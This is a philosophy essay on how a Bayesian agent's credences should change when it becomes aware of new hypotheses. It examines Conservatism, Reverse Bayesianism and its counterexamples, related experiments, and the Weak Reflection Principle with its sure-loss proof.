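# Must a learning agent keep its old credences when it discovers new hypotheses or actions?

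## What happens to a Bayesian agent's credences when it thinks of a new hypothesis?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. Bayesian epistemologists study how the degrees of belief, or credences, of an agent (whoever holds the beliefs and acts on them) should fit together at one time and change over time. When an agent learns that a proposition is true, a precise and widely accepted rule fixes her new credence in everything else she has an opinion about. But an agent may also think of a hypothesis, or an action open to her, that had never occurred to her, without learning anything about the world. Philosophers call this awareness growth. They have no accepted rule for it, and they disagree about whether the agent must keep her old credences.

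### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) gives the example of an agent who sorts people into liberals, centrists and conservatives. Her credence is 3/12 that her friend Jan is a liberal, 2/12 that Jan is a centrist and 7/12 that Jan is a conservative. The set of propositions to which she assigns credences is her agenda. She has no credence in a proposition outside her agenda, not even a credence of 0.

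Bayesians require credences to be probabilistic. The agent must have credence 1 in every tautology and 0 in every contradiction, and if two propositions cannot both be true, her credence that one or the other is true must be the sum of her credences in each. So if she has a credence that Jan is either a liberal or a centrist, it must be 5/12. An agenda may leave out some propositions. Pettigrew counts the credences on such an agenda as probabilistic if credences in the missing propositions can be added so that the whole set meets these requirements, without changing the existing credences.

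Now the agent learns for certain that Jan is not a conservative. Her credences before the change are her priors, and those after it are her posteriors. The rule for getting from one to the other is conditionalization: the posterior in any proposition X, after learning E, should be the prior in X given E. In symbols, with c for the prior and c′ for the posterior,

c′(X) = c(X & E) / c(E), provided that c(E) is greater than 0.

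Here E is the proposition that Jan is not a conservative, and its prior is 5/12. The posterior that Jan is a liberal is 3/12 divided by 5/12, or 3/5. The posterior that Jan is a centrist is 2/12 divided by 5/12, or 2/5. The credence that Jan is a conservative falls to 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a procedure that gives the same numbers and makes the idea behind the rule easier to see. The agent sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor (12/5 in this case) so that they sum to 1. She still thinks "liberal" one and a half times as probable as "centrist". That seems right, because the evidence is true in both cases and so gives her no reason to favour either. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, divides the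 rule into two requirements. Certainty requires the agent to give credence 1 to what she has learned. Rigidity requires her credences conditional on what she has learned to stay as they were.

### A proposition without a prior

Suppose instead that the agent learns nothing new about Jan but acquires the concept "leftist", and with it the proposition that Jan is a leftist. The agent takes this to be a fourth position, incompatible with the other three.

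| | Leftist | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | none | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| After learning that Jan is not a conservative | none | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
| After acquiring the concept "leftist" | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The agent cannot fill in the bottom row by conditionalizing, because the formula for her posterior in "leftist" requires a prior in "leftist and E", and she has none. There is also no obvious E, since she has changed her agenda rather than learned that a proposition already on it is true.

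Bayesians normally treat a case with no new evidence as learning a tautology, which excludes nothing and so leaves every credence unchanged. Applied to Jan, this would keep the three old credences at 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. But these already sum to 1, so the agent would have to give "leftist" a credence of 0. She would become certain, without any evidence, that Jan is not a leftist as soon as she understood the idea.

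*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) traces the difficulty to the orthodox assumption that all learning consists of updating prior beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson diagnose it similarly. Ordinary learning constrains the agent's probabilities over a given space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth changes the space itself.

Philosophers of science call the same difficulty "the problem of new theories". In John Earman's 1992 example, a physics student knows only Newton's theory of gravity. The first thing she hears about general relativity is that it entails some old data on Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory does not entail. She forms a credence in the new theory and lowers her credence in the old one. The rule governs changes in credence, so forming a credence where she had none does not break it. Lowering her credence in Newton's theory looks like a violation, though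 a reasonable one. She could not get that drop by conditionalizing on the fact about Mercury, because she never had an earlier credence below 1 in that fact.

Some Bayesians reply that conditionalization is a rule about plans. If an agent plans what to believe on learning E, she should plan to conditionalize on E. The student had no plan for a theory she had never heard of, so she broke no rule. This reply saves the rule from the counterexample, but it doesn't explain why her credence in Newton's theory ought to fall, or by how much.

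Cases like this are common outside physics too. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* describes a conservationist in Australia who is deciding whether to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants and become a pest itself. She also overlooks an available action, a targeted chemical treatment. Another case is Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. The country's decision-makers did not consider coal's effect on the climate when deciding whether to build it.

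Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent who is merely absent-minded about a possibility therefore counts as unaware of it. This definition is sensible for the study of decisions, but it includes some easier cases. Someone who forgets a familiar possibility for an afternoon may have an old credence in it to return to, whereas the agent who has just acquired the concept "leftist" has no such credence.

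### Refinement and expansion

Awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility the agent already considered into finer ones. In Pettigrew's example, the agent starts with credence 4/5 that Jan is on the left and 1/5 that Jan is on the right. She then learns that people also differ along a social axis, from authoritarian to libertarian, so her two possibilities become four: left-libertarian, left-authoritarian, right-libertarian and right-authoritarian.

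"Left" and "right" still cover every case, so the agent could keep both old credences and divide each of them, for instance into 2/5, 2/5, 1/10 and 1/10. Or she could decide that she has no reason to favour any of the four hypotheses and give each 1/4, which would lower her credence that Jan is on the left from 4/5 to 1/2. Both sets of new credences obey the probability axioms, so the requirement that credences fit together at one time cannot settle whether she should keep the old ones.

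Expansion adds a possibility outside all those considered before. Discovering "leftist" is an expansion because the agent had treated liberal, centrist and conservative as the only options. If she gives "leftist" any positive credence, her three old credences must now sum to less than 1. Suppose she gives it 1/4. She might shrink the others in proportion, to 3/16, 2/16 and 7/16, or she might take the whole 1/4 from "conservative" and leave the other two unchanged. Reverse Bayesianism, the best-known proposal for awareness growth, is roughly the view that she should shrink them in proportion, so that the ratios between certain old credences stay fixed.

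Whether growth is an expansion or a refinement depends on what the old categories meant. If the agent had used "liberal" for everyone left of centre, adding "leftist" would have split that category, which is a refinement. A new hypothesis is also a refinement if the agent's agenda already included a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Both kinds of growth can happen at once. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a filmgoer expects either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She may realise at the same moment that the film could be a drama, which is an expansion, and that its language could be easy or hard to follow, which is a refinement.

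### Arguments from bets and arguments from expected value

One of the two main ways philosophers defend a rule for credences is to show that an agent who breaks it will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. This is called a sure loss, or in older jargon a Dutch book. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent has credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to more than 1. She will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses $5 either way. Arguments about how credences should change use bets that the agent accepts at different times. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, calls a set of bets diachronic when they can't all be made at once.

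The other way is to ask which credences have the highest expected value. Their expected value is the sum of their values in each possible state of the world, each weighted by the agent's credence in that state. The value may be pragmatic, meaning what the agent gets from the actions her credences lead her to choose. Or it may be epistemic, which usually means accuracy, the closeness of her credences to 1 in truths and to 0 in falsehoods. The choice of accuracy measure matters, and most of these arguments now use a strictly proper one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. A measure is strictly proper if an agent with probabilistic credences, using them to calculate expected accuracy, always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others.

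Under the Brier score, which penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, an agent expects the lowest penalty from keeping her current credence. If her credence in rain is 0.6, her expected penalty for keeping it is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Moving to 0.5 or 0.7 would raise it to 0.25. If the penalty is instead the plain distance from the truth, she expects 0.48 for staying at 0.6 but only 0.40 for moving to 1. An agent who cared about that measure would therefore have a reason to become certain of rain without any new evidence.

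### Why only permissivists face the question

Some Bayesians already have an answer to awareness growth, because they never thought that old credences mattered. Bayesians divide over whether, as Greco and Hedden put it in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, a given body of evidence leaves just one perfectly rational state of belief. Permissivists think that it can leave more than one. Impermissivists hold the Uniqueness Thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a version for credences, which says that for any agenda and any body of evidence, rationality requires one particular assignment of credences over that agenda.

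When an agent's awareness grows, her evidence stays the same. Because her agenda changes, though, an impermissivist can accept that her credences should change too. Her new credences should depend on the new agenda and the evidence, not on her prior. One view of this type is that credences should match evidential probabilities, which are the probabilities of hypotheses given the agent's total evidence.

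Another view is that she should choose, from the credences that respect her evidence, those with the highest entropy, where entropy measures how unopinionated credences are. If she has no relevant evidence about Jan, she assigns 1/3 to each of three positions, then 1/4 to each of four once "leftist" is added. She would end up with 1/4 for each even if she had started with 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12, or any other credences.

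Pettigrew classes the defenders of maximum entropy as impermissivists and concludes that awareness growth is a problem only for permissivists. But the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Bayesian epistemology separates the two positions, and lists two prominent advocates of maximum entropy, E. T. Jaynes and Jon Williamson, as not committed to impermissivism, so Pettigrew's classification is too hasty.

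Permissivism does not guarantee that old credences matter, either. A permissivist can hold the time-slice view, on which what an agent should or may believe now depends only on the evidence she has now. Pettigrew's main point survives both qualifications. If the evidence alone settles the new credences, the prior has no role. If the evidence leaves several assignments open, the agent's own prior is the obvious candidate for narrowing them down, and the question is whether it does.

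### Three candidate answers

Conservatism is the norm that an agent whose awareness has grown should keep her credences in all the propositions on her old agenda. The Weak Reflection Principle is a norm on her updating plan, which is a function from each way her awareness might grow to the credences she would then have. It requires that, on the old agenda's propositions, her prior be a weighted average, for some set of weights, of the posteriors she might adopt under the plan. Anything Goes is the position that her prior places no constraint on her posterior.

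Pettigrew derived all three by adapting six existing arguments for conditionalization to the case where an agent's awareness grows but her evidence does not. Some of the arguments are pragmatic and some epistemic, and some are about the updating itself while others are about the agent's plans for it. All six support conditionalization when the agent learns something about the world, but they lead to different conclusions when she thinks of something new. Pettigrew finds Conservatism implausibly strict.

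## Should the ratios between the old credences stay the same?

Conservatism leaves no credence for "leftist". Reverse Bayesianism frees some by lowering the agent's three old credences about Jan while keeping their ratios the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced the norm and its name in 2013, and the philosopher Richard Bradley, among others, has defended a version of it. The norm faces counterexamples, although it looks like a sensible compromise between keeping every old credence and keeping none. Philosophers who accept the counterexamples disagree about what is wrong with it.

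### The rule and its appeal

With c for the agent's credences before her awareness grows and c′ for her credences afterwards, the rule is

c(X) / c(Y) = c′(X) / c′(Y)

for every X and Y, each with positive credence, in a chosen subset of the old agenda. The choice of subset matters. If it contained both a proposition and its negation, the agent could change neither credence, because the two must sum to 1 both before and after. Steele and Stefánsson avoid this by applying the rule only to pairs of incompatible "basic" propositions, which contain no "not", "and" or "or".

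Suppose an agent has credences of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 in three hypotheses that she takes to be exhaustive. She then thinks of a fourth hypothesis, incompatible with the other three, and gives it 1/4. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to divide the remaining 3/4 among the old hypotheses in the same ratios as before. Conservatism requires her to keep her old credences, which already sum to 1, so it leaves nothing for the new hypothesis.

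| | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Third hypothesis | New rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | none |
| Reverse Bayesianism | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Conservatism | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

The rule does not determine how much credence the rival should get. Giving it 1/10 would be just as acceptable, and would leave the old hypotheses with 9/20, 3/10 and 3/20.

When a discovery only refines an exhaustive list of hypotheses, Reverse Bayesianism and Conservatism require the same thing. Suppose the agent discovers instead that her first hypothesis comes in two versions. The three old hypotheses still cover every case, so their credences must still sum to 1, and keeping them in the ratio 3:2:1 means keeping them at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. She can divide the 1/2 between the two versions as she likes. Any objection to Reverse Bayesianism in such a case therefore also applies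 to Conservatism.

The rule is appealing largely because it resembles conditionalization, which also preserved the ratio of "liberal" to "centrist" when the agent learned that Jan is not a conservative. Reverse Bayesianism is conditionalization in reverse. If the agent with credences of 3/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 later learned that the new rival was false, conditionalization would return her to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

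Bradley's version, Rigid Extension, puts this in terms of conditional credences. Let T be the proposition that one of the possibilities on the old list is true. Then for every X on the old agenda,

c′(X given T) = c(X).

In the example, c′(T) is 3/4, and the new credence in the first hypothesis given T is 3/8 divided by 3/4, which is 1/2 again. Rigid Extension entails that the ratios between credences in old propositions stay the same whenever the new possibility excludes those propositions. If an old proposition could be true alongside the new possibility, an agent can follow one rule without following the other.

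### Discoveries that favour one old hypothesis over another

Some reasons for changing the ratios are bad. Suppose the agent knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative. She then realises there are two kinds of liberal. If she still gives every possibility she can name equal credence, each of the four gets 1/4, and her credence that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Under reverse Bayesianism, she would instead split the original 1/3 between the two kinds of liberal and leave her other credences unchanged.

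A defender of the rule can reply that subcategories should not count equally with whole categories. If they did, a friend who taught the agent to distinguish nine kinds of liberal would raise her credence that Jan is a liberal to 9/11 without telling her anything about Jan. This seems a good reply to anyone who counts possibilities mechanically. But it does not show that a new distinction can never be a reason to change the ratios, and Steele and Stefánsson describe a case in which it seems to be one.

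Steele and Stefánsson's filmgoer, who expects a thriller or a comedy, realises that the language might be easy or hard to follow. He thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so he considers easy language much more likely. He also associates easy language with thrillers, so he becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers, so I'll suppose that he began with credence 1/2 in each genre. He now has credence 0.8 that the language is easy, 0.7 that the film is a thriller if the language is easy, and 0.3 that it is a thriller if the language is hard. His new credence in a thriller is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. His discovery is a pure refinement, so he has violated Conservatism as well as Reverse Bayesianism, but he doesn't seem irrational.

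Another of their cases is an expansion. A man's partner has told him that she must work late, but he sees her enter his best friend's house and becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Someone else points out that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to him. Suppose his credences were 0.8 that they are having an affair, 0.16 that they are just warm friends and 0.04 that they are mere acquaintances. He now gives the party a credence of 0.5. If they are planning a party, he is sure that they are just warm friends, and if they aren't, he keeps his old credences. His credence in an affair falls to 0.4, and his credence that they are warm friends rises to 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58. The ratio between the two has gone from 5:1 to about 0.7:1.

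The man has broken Reverse Bayesianism but not Rigid Extension, because his credences given that one of the old explanations is true are the same as before. A defender might therefore settle for Rigid Extension, which Steele and Stefánsson state in a general form as Awareness Rigidity. They leave open whether an expansion can ever rationally break it. But this doesn't help with refinement, where the old possibilities still cover everything. Awareness Rigidity then requires every old credence to stay the same, and some of the filmgoer's changed.

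Steele and Stefánsson also cite the nineteenth-century physicists who had never considered special relativity. When they learned of Einstein's theory, their relative confidence in rival claims about the speed of light changed. This example is weaker than the others because Steele and Stefánsson attribute the change to the physicists' acceptance of the theory as well as their awareness of it, and accepting it presumably took evidence.

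One way defenders can resist these cases is to claim that the propositions have changed, so that "they are having an affair" expresses something different once the party is a possibility. Then no old ratio has changed, because the old propositions are gone. Steele and Stefánsson object that this makes the rule much less interesting. If every discovery replaced the old propositions, the rule would have no old ratios left to preserve.

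Another response is that the filmgoer was merely correcting careless reasoning, since he already knew what the owner was like. Steele and Stefánsson accept that he already had most of what he needed to reach his conclusion. But he had not considered that the language of a film can be easier or harder, and he could not reach the conclusion without considering this.

The most promising defence splits the change into two steps. On this view, the filmgoer's awareness first grows with the ratios intact, and he then revises his credences for some further reason. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps that could justify the second. The numbers above support this objection. His credences that the language is easy and that an easy film is a thriller already imply a credence of at least 0.56 in a thriller. To keep that credence at 1/2 during the first step, he would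 have to suspend one of those opinions and then recover it a moment later for no reason.

### The singer in the shower and the two-sided coin

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against the rule without relying on a discovery that favours one side. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and has credence 1/2 that the singer is the landlord and 1/2 that it is Bob. As far as she knows, Bob is the only tenant, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 1/2. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

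If the ratio between "tenant" and "Bob" stays at 1:1, the guest's new credences in the two must be equal. But the other tenant is a tenant and is not Bob, so

c′(Tenant) = c′(Bob) + c′(Other).

The two credences can be equal only if c′(Other) is 0. The guest can think of the other tenant, but the rule forces her to be certain that he is not the one singing.

Restricting the rule to incompatible propositions does not help, even though it exempts the pair "Bob" and "tenant", which are compatible because Bob is a tenant. "Landlord" and "tenant" are incompatible and exhaustive, so the rule keeps both at 1/2. "Landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so Bob must stay at 1/2 too, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant.

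The guest would do better to preserve only the ratio between "landlord" and "Bob". If she gives the other tenant 0.2, she has 0.4 for the landlord and 0.4 for Bob, and her credence that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6. This seems right, since there may now be two tenants who could be singing. Steele and Stefánsson propose a restricted version of the rule, examined by Mahtani, that permits this answer. It requires the ratio between two propositions to stay the same only when the awareness growth is evidentially irrelevant to the pair. The growth is irrelevant if the new propositions exclude both members of the pair, or if supposing that one of the new propositions is true leaves their ratio unchanged.

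Mahtani's other case is a counterexample to this restriction. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An observer has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/2 in tails, and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then becomes aware that some coins show Stonehenge there instead. Her old credences and the logical relations between the propositions are the same as in the shower case. Yet she should obviously keep heads and tails at 1/2 each and take the credence for Stonehenge from her credence in "lion".

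| | Landlord / heads | Tenant / tails | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| After, for the singer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After, for the coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under Steele and Stefánsson's restriction, the observer would have to keep her credences in heads and "lion" equal, because Stonehenge excludes both. Her credence in heads would then fall below 1/2 just because she had learned about a design on the other side of the coin. Since the two cases have the same form, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both. An agent can still choose the right subset of propositions in each case, but then her choice rather than the rule determines which ratios stay the same.

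The restriction is also weak in cases of refinement. "Easy" and "hard" together cover every film, so supposing that one of them is true adds nothing. The condition that the discovery be irrelevant to thrillers and comedies then means only that the ratio between them has not changed, so the restricted rule requires the filmgoer to preserve the ratio only if he has already preserved it.

### Where the rule goes wrong

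Steele and Stefánsson attribute the problem to the idea of a minimal change. Conditionalization can leave some credences alone because it is clear which ones the evidence affects. They argue that this is less clear when awareness grows. In their model, a possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic proposition that the agent is aware of. When the filmgoer becomes aware of easy and hard language, every assignment gets longer, so "thriller" now covers a completely different set of possibilities. Since no credence is clearly unaffected by the discovery, they conclude that the agent need not hold any part of her old credences fixed. In their view, ratios stay the same when a discovery is irrelevant to a pair of propositions, but rationality does not require this in general.

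The argument may prove less than they want, because an agent can redescribe every possibility without having a reason to change her credence in any of them. For example, discovering that a coin may have Stonehenge on it is no reason to change one's credence in heads. Their examples are stronger evidence against the rule than their model is.

Mahtani thinks the standard description of the agent leaves out her dispositional attitudes, which show up in how she would react or bet even though she has no conscious thought on the matter. Suppose the guest suddenly learns that another tenant is singing. If she is visiting for the first time and the place looks like communal accommodation, she will be mildly surprised. If she is a close friend who has often stayed in the cosy flat and never heard of a third resident, she will be astonished. The possibility had not crossed her mind in either case.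 Mahtani explains the difference by her dispositional attitudes.

On one version of this view, the guest had a credence in the other tenant all along, so she can update by conditionalization as usual. Something in the tone of the singing might both bring the possibility to mind and raise her credence that a tenant is singing. The observer's credence in tails stays the same, because the sight of a coin with Stonehenge on it is not evidence for tails. Conditionalization gives the right answer in both cases, so Reverse Bayesianism is not needed.

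This is plausible for forgotten buses and unnoticed flatmates. It is much less plausible for a theory that requires new concepts, and Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts and childhood learning. She also grants that credences sometimes shift without any new evidence when a possibility comes to mind, and regards this as a general problem for Bayesians. It is also unclear whether her two cases need hidden attitudes. The observer already believes that the coin is fair, which gives her a reason for credence 1/2 in tails that has nothing to do with lions. The guest had credence 1/2 in "tenant" only because she could think of just one tenant. The two credences were held for different reasons, which a list of credences does not include.

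Roussos tries to defend the rule against Mahtani's cases by separating awareness revision from belief extension. The agent must first work out how her old propositions correspond to the new ones, then extend her credences. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, a master's thesis by Romanovskiy (2022), sets out the idea using an embedding, a tool from Roussos's earlier work. An embedding maps each old proposition to exactly one new proposition, never maps two to the same one, and preserves "and" and "or". It need not preserve "not", because the negation of an old hypothesis may cover more once new rivals are available.

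For the guest, "Bob" and "a tenant" were two names for one possibility. If she maps that possibility to "Bob", the rule will preserve the ratio of landlord to Bob. Likewise, if the observer maps hers to "tails" rather than to "lion", the rule will preserve the ratio of heads to tails. Roussos's model leaves the choice of map to the agent. He proposes that she choose conservatively, keeping whatever prior reasoning about the structure of her possibilities the discovery has not disturbed, but he works this out only for a special case and calls the proposal partial. The agent can therefore apply the rule only after she has chosen a map, and that choice is the hard part. The filmgoer is still a problem for the rule, because the ratio changes even though it is obvious which new proposition corresponds to "thriller".

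Romanovskiy makes the same point with a quiz contestant, Jill, who must name the period in which Offa of Mercia ruled. She has no idea, so she sets her credences in proportion to the length of each period between AD 1 and AD 2000. She dates the Middle Ages from 750 to 1400, so her credence in them is 0.325, and her credence in the modern period is 0.1. A historian friend then mentions the distinction between the early, high and late Middle Ages. This makes Jill think that the Middle Ages began earlier, in about 500, so her credence in them rises to 0.45, while her credence in the modern period stays at 0.1. The ratio between the two credences rises from 3.25 to 4.5, even though the embedding is the natural one.

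Romanovskiy still recommends the rule as the default. When it fails, he takes this as a sign that the agent framed her problem badly and should set it up again. For Jill, this means keeping the same four options and resetting her credences to match the new dates. In another of his cases, Jill changes her whole basis for assigning credences, and he thinks she should investigate further before settling on new ones. This advice is reasonable, but Jill cannot use it to work out when the rule has failed, because she must already have judged on other grounds that the ratio should change.

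Jill's case also suggests that awareness growth and evidence are hard to separate. Her friend's remark gave her both a new distinction and a reason to think that the Middle Ages were longer. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule for such cases, on the grounds that becoming aware can itself carry information. For instance, if doctors have a name for a variant of a disease, that is some reason to think that the variant exists.

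In Piermont's example, a patient has credence 1/2 in disease A, 1/4 in B and 1/4 in C. His doctor explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. The patient first divides his credence in C between the variants, perhaps giving each 1/8, and then conditionalizes on not having C2, which leaves 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. The ratio of A to B is still 2:1, but the ratio of A to C has gone from 2:1 to 4:1. Piermont calls this rule extended Bayesianism. Under this rule, the ratio between two old propositions must stay the same if the evidence excludes no part of either. If it excludes part of only one, the ratio can move only in favour of the other. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) similarly loosened Karni and Vierø's original model so that a discovery can rule out states the agent had thought possible.

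What extended Bayesianism requires depends on the evidence. If the evidence leaves no old proposition wholly intact, extended Bayesianism requires only that credences of 0 stay at 0. Piermont compares such discoveries to paradigm shifts. If the evidence excludes nothing, the agent must keep all her old credences, as Conservatism requires. The filmgoer has not ruled out either kind of language, so Piermont's rule would require him to keep his credence in a thriller at 1/2. Anyone who finds his 0.62 reasonable will think this too strict. Piermont also represents awareness growth as a finer view of one fixed space of possibilities, so the rule fits refinement better than the discovery of a rival outside the old list.

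### Do people keep the ratios?

Economists have tested whether people preserve these ratios, though that does not settle whether they should. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ran an experiment with 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. Participants watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn that held 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked with a prize of 190. They did not know these proportions and had to estimate them. The experimenters then revealed a new prize from a second urn and emptied that urn's 15 balls into the first. Participants estimated the share of each of the three prizes, and could earn more by reporting their estimates honestly.

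The new prize was low (15 tokens) for some participants and high (375 tokens) for others. Some had heard that the first urn contained "two and only two prizes", while others had heard that the experimenters might add new balls. Someone who knew exactly what the urns contained would estimate the shares at 40% and 60% before the change, and at 32%, 48% and 20% after it. The new balls should therefore lower both old estimates without changing the ratio between them.

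On average the ratio hardly moved, with mean changes in the four groups ranging from −0.039 to 0.016. A Bayesian test comparing how well the data fit "no change" and "some change" favoured no change in every group, by factors of about 7 to 16. But a rank test found a departure from the rule in one group, the participants who had heard that new balls might arrive and then saw the high prize. In that group, 61 of 100 raised the ratio and 29 lowered it.

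Individual participants also varied a good deal around the averages. Only 68 of the 343 participants in the analysis kept the ratio exactly constant, and most of the others changed it slightly, in one direction or the other. The result supports the claim that people have no strong systematic tendency to break the rule, which is weaker than the claim that they follow it.

The urn is also an easy case for Reverse Bayesianism. The new prize excluded the old ones, and everyone could see that the experimenters had not removed any of the original balls. Steele, Stefánsson and Mahtani would all expect a rational participant to preserve the ratio here. When the researchers registered a follow-up, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, they acknowledged that behaviour that obeys the rule is "indistinguishable from a null result" in a design like this, and they planned an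 experiment in which the underlying proportions could change. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, reports that participants preserve the ratios when parts of the old world carry over into the new one, but eventually abandon their old model for a different one when a complete change of regime is possible.

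## What does the Weak Reflection Principle require, and how much does it constrain?

The Weak Reflection Principle relates an agent's old credences to all the credences she might adopt, depending on what she discovers, whereas Reverse Bayesianism relates them only to the credences she does adopt. She may become much more confident that Jan is a liberal, for instance, provided that some other possible discovery would have made her less confident. The case for the principle looks strong, because a bookmaker can make a sure profit from an agent who violates it. How much it constrains her depends on how many discoveries she might make. It permits almost any change of mind when there are several possible discoveries, but no change when there is only one.

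### A weighted average of the possible posteriors

Suppose an agent's awareness could grow in n different ways, and her updating plan gives her a posterior for each. Leave aside her credences in the new propositions, and let r1, …, rn be what remains of these posteriors on the old agenda. As Pettigrew formulates the principle, there must be weights λ1, …, λn, none of them negative and together summing to 1, such that

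c(X) = λ1r1(X) + λ2r2(X) + … + λnrn(X)

for every proposition X on the old agenda.

The same weights must work for every proposition. Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, gives an example in which no weights work. An agent has credence 0.3 in X and 0.6 in Y, and later she will have either credence 0 in both or credence 1 in both. Each of her present credences lies between the two values it might take later. But any weighted average of the two posteriors gives X and Y the same credence. Her prior does not, so she violates the principle.

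The principle descends from Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, states it as a rule about conditional credences. On the supposition that she will have certain credences tomorrow, the agent should have those same credences today. If r1, …, rn are the only credences she might have tomorrow, and Ri is the proposition that she will have ri, it follows that

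c(X) = c(R1)r1(X) + c(R2)r2(X) + … + c(Rn)rn(X).

The weights here are the agent's own credences about her future credences. Suppose she thinks that tomorrow's forecast will leave her with credence 0.8 or 0.4 in rain, and she has credence 1/4 that it will be 0.8. Reflection then requires her credence in rain today to be 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5. The Weak Reflection Principle would allow any credence from 0.4 to 0.8, because it requires only that some weights produce her prior. (An agent who satisfies the stricter equation has the martingale property, for which researchers have tested language models.)

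An agent who has never thought of leftists has no credence that she will soon think of them, because she would already need the concept to have that credence. So she lacks the weights that Reflection uses. This is an obstacle for arguments that calculate the expected value of her updating plan, but the Weak Reflection Principle avoids it because its weights need not be credences.

The principle also avoids a well-known objection to Reflection. As Spohn points out, a person's future self is not always better informed, because she may forget things, be tired or take drugs. In an example Pettigrew takes from the philosopher David Christensen, someone knows that a hallucinogen will soon make her very confident that she can fly. Reflection implies that she should be confident of it now. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics who used such cases and generalised Reflection, this time without relying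 on arguments from bets. This version requires only that each present credence lie within the range of its possible future values. Pettigrew's principle is slightly stronger because it applies to all the agent's credences together.

Under the Weak Reflection Principle, the drug-taker is still irrational, but only for combining her present doubt with her later confidence. Pettigrew accepts this result because he thinks the later confidence is irrational anyway.

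### A sure loss for anyone who breaks it

Suppose the agent's credence in X is 1/2, and every posterior in her plan gives X at least 7/12. No weighted average of these posteriors can be as low as 1/2, so she violates the principle. She now thinks £6 is a fair price for a bet that pays £12 if X is true, so she sells that bet to a bookmaker for £6. After her awareness has grown, he offers to sell it back to her for £7. She now thinks it is worth at least £7, so she accepts. The two bets cancel out, and she has lost £1 whether X is true or false. If she insists on expecting a profit each time, he can buy at £6.10 and sell at £6.90, and she still loses 80p.

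Pettigrew proves that this can happen to any agent who breaks the principle. His paper is mainly about agents who become certain of something false, but the theorem holds whatever causes credences to change. The proof treats a set of credences as a point in space, with one coordinate for each possible world. The weighted averages of the possible posteriors fill a region with no dents or holes. For two posteriors it is a line segment, and for three it is usually a triangle. A prior that breaks the principle lies outside this region.

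By a standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat boundary with the prior on one side and the whole region on the other. The direction of the boundary determines the stakes for a package of bets, A. Because every posterior lies on the far side from the prior, there are two prices, m and m′, such that

expected value of A under each ri < m < m′ < expected value of A under c.

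The agent will therefore pay m′ for the package now and sell it for m later, whichever posterior she adopts. She loses the difference.

In the example with X and Y, the package consists of buying a £10 bet on Y and selling a £10 bet on X. With her present credences, the agent values it at £6 − £3 = £3. Later she will value it at nothing, because she will have the same credence in both propositions. She will therefore pay £2 for it now and willingly sell it for £1 later.

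Conversely, if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors, no bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit in this way, even if he chooses his later bets after seeing which posterior the agent has adopted. She accepts a bet only if its expected value is at least zero by her credences at the time. Her expected total winnings, averaged over the posteriors with the weights that yield her prior, must therefore also be at least zero. If she lost money in every case, that average would be negative.

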